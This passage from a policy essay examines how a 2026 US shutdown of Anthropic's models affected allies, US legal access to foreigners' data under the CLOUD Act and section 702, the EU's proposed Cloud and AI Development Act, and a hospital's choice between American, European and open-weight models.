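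Allies have also failed to get a political guarantee. Britain asked for an exemption from the June controls and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital official, went to Washington in the summer to sign the EU's entry into Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get one, according to Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*.

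At the G7 summit of wealthy democracies, held in France days after the shutdown, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), diplomats said the partners might be countries or companies. Such a scheme would make access more predictable for the chosen partners, but it would also formalise Washington's power to choose them.

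### Reactions to the shutdown

Foreign leaders treated the shutdown more as a warning about dependence than as an attack on them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong", but that countries would be at fault if they did not diversify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was harsher, calling the American reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). DW reports that he also warned during the summit that France would not buy such models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked at the G7 for "broad and inclusive" access.

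The European Commission objected mainly to being treated like an adversary. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures should not be "discriminatory against partners". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was conciliatory, saying that Europe and the United States had to be strong partners in AI because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). In July the Commission acknowledged in an action plan that companies develop frontier capabilities mostly outside the EU and that access to them often depends on opaque processes (Sevenard and Cook, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, 2026).

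The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects the views of researchers who agreed that Europe had a problem but disagreed about the remedy. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips like the one that created the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build rivals to Mythos or Fable 5 and should not try. He proposed securing access through contracts, with credible trade threats and American companies' need for European data centres as leverage.

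Röttger's plan is cheaper, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, so the plan depends on the trade threats being strong enough to influence Washington. Kutyniok's plan would give Europe more independence, but only after years of spending, and the resulting models might still be worse.

The shutdown was good news for some businesses. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian developer Cohere, reported a "huge" amount of interest from new customers, and Florian Douetteau, who runs the French AI firm Dataiku, called it a "fantastic moment" for Europe, according to Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. Their enthusiasm deserves some skepticism, since Cohere and Dataiku gain when customers look for alternatives.

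### American access to foreigners' data

American law lets agencies obtain the data that foreign users leave with the supplier of an American model, so these users can be exposed even if they keep full access to the model. Criminal investigators and intelligence agencies rely on different laws.

The *CLOUD Act* of 2018, which remains in force, lets criminal investigators demand any data in the "possession, custody or control" of a provider under American jurisdiction. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty strategic options for Swiss authorities* explains that control of the data is enough, even if the servers are in Europe. If a prosecutor in New York is investigating a fraud and a suspect in Lyon keeps his files with an American cloud company, the prosecutor can serve a demand on the company in the United States, and the company has to retrieve the files from its data centre in Paris.

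The main safeguard is that investigators must obtain a warrant to read the content of stored communications, as CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* points out. They cannot use the CLOUD Act to collect everything a foreign hospital stores in the hope of finding something.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies make American providers hand over foreigners' communications without a warrant for each target. Once a year, a secret court approves the categories of intelligence the government may collect and its procedures for choosing targets. Officials then choose the targets, who must be foreigners they believe to be outside the United States. The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel,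 2026).

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the day Lutnick sent his directive to Anthropic, but collection continues. The court had already approved this year's programme, and the law lets it run until that approval expires on 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wants a renewal soon, because companies might otherwise refuse to comply.

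In April the House voted to renew the law until 2029, but in June the Senate declined to take up the bill. The administration wants Congress to restore the law, and some of its supporters would attach it to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November the two sides had not settled that question, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They disagree over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans. Neither side proposes a warrant for foreigners, so the outcome matters little to foreigners unless Congress lets the programme end.

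Foreigners have some protection from American electronic spying. In 2022 President Biden issued an executive order that limited the purposes of this spying and created a review court for complaints from people in approved places, including the EU. A later president can change the order without Congress.

There is little evidence that agencies have used these laws against European public bodies. In 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal chief, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. The question concerned data from a purchasing body for schools and town halls (Heise's *Not sovereign*). Carniaux replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before," as Kunert reported in The Register. Outsiders cannot check his claim about the past because demands under section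 702 are secret. Public accounts of section 702 also contain no figures for conversations with AI models.

Investigators would want such conversations because people often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box. Poulson notes that the wiretapping company PenLink works hard to train investigators to obtain suspects' Google search histories, and he expects chatbot records to become just as important.

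### What storage in Europe does and does not prevent

American suppliers often respond to these worries by offering to keep data in Europe. This puts the data under European privacy law and makes it easier for European regulators to inspect the data centre. But the supplier still controls the data, and the CLOUD Act applies based on control. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne reached the same conclusion in an opinion for Germany's interior ministry, which released it only after a freedom-of-information request (Heise's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*).

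The board of EU data protection authorities holds that European law leaves few grounds for obeying a CLOUD Act demand, and that a foreign court's decision is not by itself a sufficient reason to transfer personal data, according to CMS's *EDPB rules on the CLOUD Act*. An American provider that receives a warrant for data in Frankfurt may therefore have to break either American or European law. This gives it good reason to contest the warrant, but it might not win.

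Encryption protects stored data better than the choice of where to store it. If a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the only key, the cloud company can hand over only scrambled text. This works well for archives but much less well for AI, because a model has to process readable text to answer a question about it. Whoever runs the model can usually see that text, at least briefly.

Local storage also does not help keep a service running. A model hosted in a Frankfurt data centre would have gone offline on 12 June along with one in Virginia.

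### Usage limits that protect only Americans

Intelligence agencies have long collected more than their analysts can read. An AI model can translate, summarise and connect millions of messages, so limits on using AI for surveillance now matter to people whose data an agency already holds. As far as is known, the limits that OpenAI and Google have agreed with the Pentagon do not protect most foreigners.

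Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over a surveillance ban that also protected only Americans. Poulson notes that on the day Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, he wrote that his company supported AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". His main argument for the ban, that existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible, applies equally to surveillance outside the United States. Poulson asked OpenAI about its ethical limits on American wiretaps of non-Americans, and the company did not reply.

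American officials very probably use these models on foreigners' communications. Anthropic's terms explicitly allowed military customers to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude, and the NSA, which collects many of these communications, has reportedly adopted Anthropic's Mythos. But no public document shows officials using a model to sort the private messages of ordinary people in an allied country, so the extent of such use is unknown.

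The companies' position has a reasonable defence, because nearly every country protects its own citizens from its spies more than it protects foreigners, and a limit covering all foreigners would stop an agency from using AI to follow a hostile army. Germany is a partial exception. Its Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. A company could also base its limits on the type of surveillance instead of nationality, allowing AI analysis of chosen intelligence targets but forbidding bulk profiling of people not suspected of anything. None of the published Pentagon terms does this.

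### Suppliers that depend on a foreign state

A customer may also worry that its supplier could be reluctant to refuse requests from a state that owns much of the company or provides much of its income. The state might ask for information about other customers, or for priority when chips are scarce.

Europe already has chip suppliers that are partly owned by foreign governments. An Abu Dhabi state fund owns most of GlobalFoundries, which has a large factory in Dresden. The US government now holds a small stake in GlobalFoundries and a much larger one in Intel. Neither shareholding is known to have harmed a European customer.

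The concern applies less to the companies that build AI models, because the US government has announced no stake in any of them and its known contracts provide little of their revenue. The government's influence over these companies comes from its legal powers, which would be the same if it bought nothing from them.

Palantir, which depends more on sales to governments, fits the description better. According to Al Jazeera, German media reported in April that the country's armed forces would not give it contracts, citing concern about private companies' access to national data. In June France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace Palantir. Palantir responded that it had renewed its contract with the agency for several years in late 2025 and that the contract remained fully in effect.

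Buyers can protect themselves by asking who owns a supplier, which rights come with the shares, and whether the owner can see customers' data. Intel's agreement with the Commerce Department is good on the last point because it gives the government no right to company information. Choosing a domestic supplier avoids the problem of foreign ownership only for buyers in that supplier's country. A Moroccan ministry that bought from a French company would have to ask the same questions about the French government.

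### Allies that gain from the ties

Some foreign governments benefit from the closeness between Washington and its AI companies. Before the June directive, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could search their own systems for weaknesses. These organisations included health care, power, water and communications providers. Al Jazeera put the total number of organisations at 200. OpenAI has similarly opened its cyber-defence programme to Ukraine.

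Governments that share intelligence with the United States gain most. Anthropic has worked with Australia's Office of National Intelligence, as well as the CIA, since at least late 2023, according to Poulson. American officials argue that section 702 protects allies. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) reports that Stewart Baker, once the NSA's top lawyer, told Congress that the programme had helped to disrupt terrorist attacks "here and abroad". Allies that receive warnings based on this surveillance benefit from it, though it may also cover their own citizens.

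The CLOUD Act also benefits some foreign governments by letting the United States sign agreements under which their police can request data directly from American companies. Britain and Australia have both signed one, so a detective in Manchester can get a suspect's messages without waiting for the American courts.

These gains come at Washington's discretion. Britain, one of the United States' closest intelligence partners, could not get an exemption in June. When Lutnick began to ease the controls, he allowed only American organisations to use Mythos 5. Hospitals and power companies in allied countries had to wait until he lifted the controls for everybody.

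### Why Washington may hesitate to cut off customers

European businesses have run their email, payments and records on American software for decades, and very few have lost access. The EU relies on non-EU suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS told Raconteur that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of control over their AI and data.

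Cutting off customers also harms the United States. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, added that export controls always encourage alternative suppliers, and that the uncertainty favours open models. Reiners argues that this makes European fears of a "kill switch" overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty response to a reported security flaw, and says that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so in ways that hurt American companies less.

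The history of encryption supports him to some extent. In the 1990s the US government used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption. Free programs such as PGP spread anyway, and the controls handicapped American companies for no real gain in security. Solicitors Journal, which makes the comparison, says AI differs for now because a frontier model needs a data centre to run, and Anthropic can switch off a model on its own servers, whereas nobody could recall copies of PGP.

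Because of these costs, Washington will probably rarely use its power as a deliberate threat, but they are less likely to prevent sudden decisions. In June the Commerce Department acted without a formal review by other agencies, even though the companies lost sales as a result. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warned that a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage the European economy once everyday processes depend on strong AI. Most foreign customers are more likely to face a short interruption without warning, which is much easier to prepare for than a permanent embargo.

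### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU's main legislative response is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, nine days before the shutdown. It would make it simpler to build data centres and set common rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the proposal responds to a shortage of computing capacity and to dependence on foreign providers. The proposal is not yet law, and the Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that two members of the Parliament presented a draft report on 11 November, which is not the Parliament's final position.

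The proposal sorts cloud services into four assurance levels. The German article *Cloud*, on digital-magazin.de, lists each level's main requirement and the share of government data that the Commission expects to fall under it.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centres | 70 per cent |
| 2 | No non-EU state can switch the service off remotely | 20 per cent |
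| 3 | Company has its seat and control in the EU; staff are European nationals | 9 per cent |
| 4 | Requirements extend to the hardware | About 1 per cent (the remainder) |

On these figures, 70 per cent of government data would get the level of protection that is weakest against both American warrants and shutdowns. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, 2026) concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build European alternatives. Critics outside the EU, by contrast, object that the proposal discriminates against foreign suppliers.

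The Parliament's draft report would go further by applying one European standard in place of 27 national interpretations. It would also require private operators in critical sectors such as energy and health to assess which of their activities need level 2 or above (techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*). Reinier van Lanschot, one of its two rapporteurs, asked whether a court today would be followed by a ministry, a hospital or a grid operator tomorrow, probably with the Khan case in mind (Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*).

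### Domestic models, open weights and several suppliers

A sovereign cloud is of limited use if the best model that runs on it is American, so some governments are buying domestic models. Lecornu announced in June that the French civil service would get a tool based on models from Mistral, a Paris company and Europe's only large developer of AI models. Mistral was then in talks to nearly double its valuation to €20 billion. Geiping thinks Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and that Europe lacks the data centres and power stations that a serious rival would need. Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo Institute, estimates that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure and the United States 75 per cent.

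The Commission seems to have accepted part of this diagnosis. Von der Leyen said in September that Europe need not develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, and that its advantage lies in high-quality industrial data. A factory may do very well with a specialised model, but the policy leaves Europe reliant on others for the most capable general models, which became unavailable in June.

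Open-weight models offer a quicker way out, because no government can switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own machines. Many of the best, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, are Chinese. Reiners describes them as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run, while Solicitors Journal puts them several months behind.

Running a Chinese model locally sends no data to China. But its developers decided how it answers politically sensitive questions, and a customer cannot easily find every flaw they left in it. Using Chinese models is also awkward for the EU, which now calls China a "systemic rival". Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen says nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their weights. A copy that a hospital had already downloaded would keep working but slowly become outdated.

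Using several suppliers is the simplest precaution, and Douetteau considers it unreasonable for a company to rely on a single foreign model. This protects a customer if one supplier fails or raises its prices, but it offers less protection against US government action if every supplier is American. In June the government's request to OpenAI also delayed general access to GPT-5.6. A customer worried about US government orders needs at least one supplier outside American jurisdiction, or a model running on its own machines.

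Carney has proposed a coalition in which "middle powers" such as Canada, Britain, Japan and Korea would share computing resources and use their companies' place in the supply chain as leverage. The EU has strong leverage through the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing advanced chips. Using it as a threat could cost European industry a great deal, so it is useful mainly because the US government knows the EU has it.

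### A hospital choosing a supplier

Suppose a public hospital in the Netherlands wants AI to draft the letters patients take home. It discharges 150 patients a day, and a good model saves a doctor ten minutes a letter. The hospital has three realistic options.

| | American model in a Frankfurt data centre | Mistral model on a European-owned cloud | Open-weight model on the hospital's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
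| Can Washington stop it? | Yes, by an order to the supplier | Not by an order to an American AI company | No |
| Can US agencies demand the data? | Yes, from the supplier | Only if the provider falls under US jurisdiction | Not from a supplier |
| Main drawback | Exposure to American law | Weaker model | Weaker model, and the hospital needs staff to run it |

The American option would probably meet level 1 of the proposed act because the data stays in Europe. Level 2 would be hard to meet, because the supplier would have to show that no foreign state could shut the service down.

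If a shutdown lasted 18 days, as the one in June did, the hospital's doctors would lose 25 hours a day, or 450 hours in total. If the hospital kept an open-weight model ready that saved seven minutes a letter instead of ten, they would lose 135 hours. A tested fallback would therefore prevent most of the loss, and the hospital could keep using the better model whenever it was available.

Quality could matter more than either figure. Suppose that in a trial the American model got a patient's medicines wrong in one letter out of 200, and the local model in one out of 50. At 150 letters a day, the local model would make about 820 more such mistakes a year, and doctors would have to catch them. On these invented numbers, the hospital should use the American model, remove names and addresses before sending letters, and rehearse the switch to the local model every few months. If the two models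 made equally many errors, the local model would be the better choice, because it avoids the shutdown risk and the legal exposure.

A foreign ministry preparing for trade talks with Washington would do better to run a model on its own servers, even if that model is weaker. Its drafts are the kind of foreign intelligence that section 702 is meant to collect, and removing names would not hide its negotiating position.
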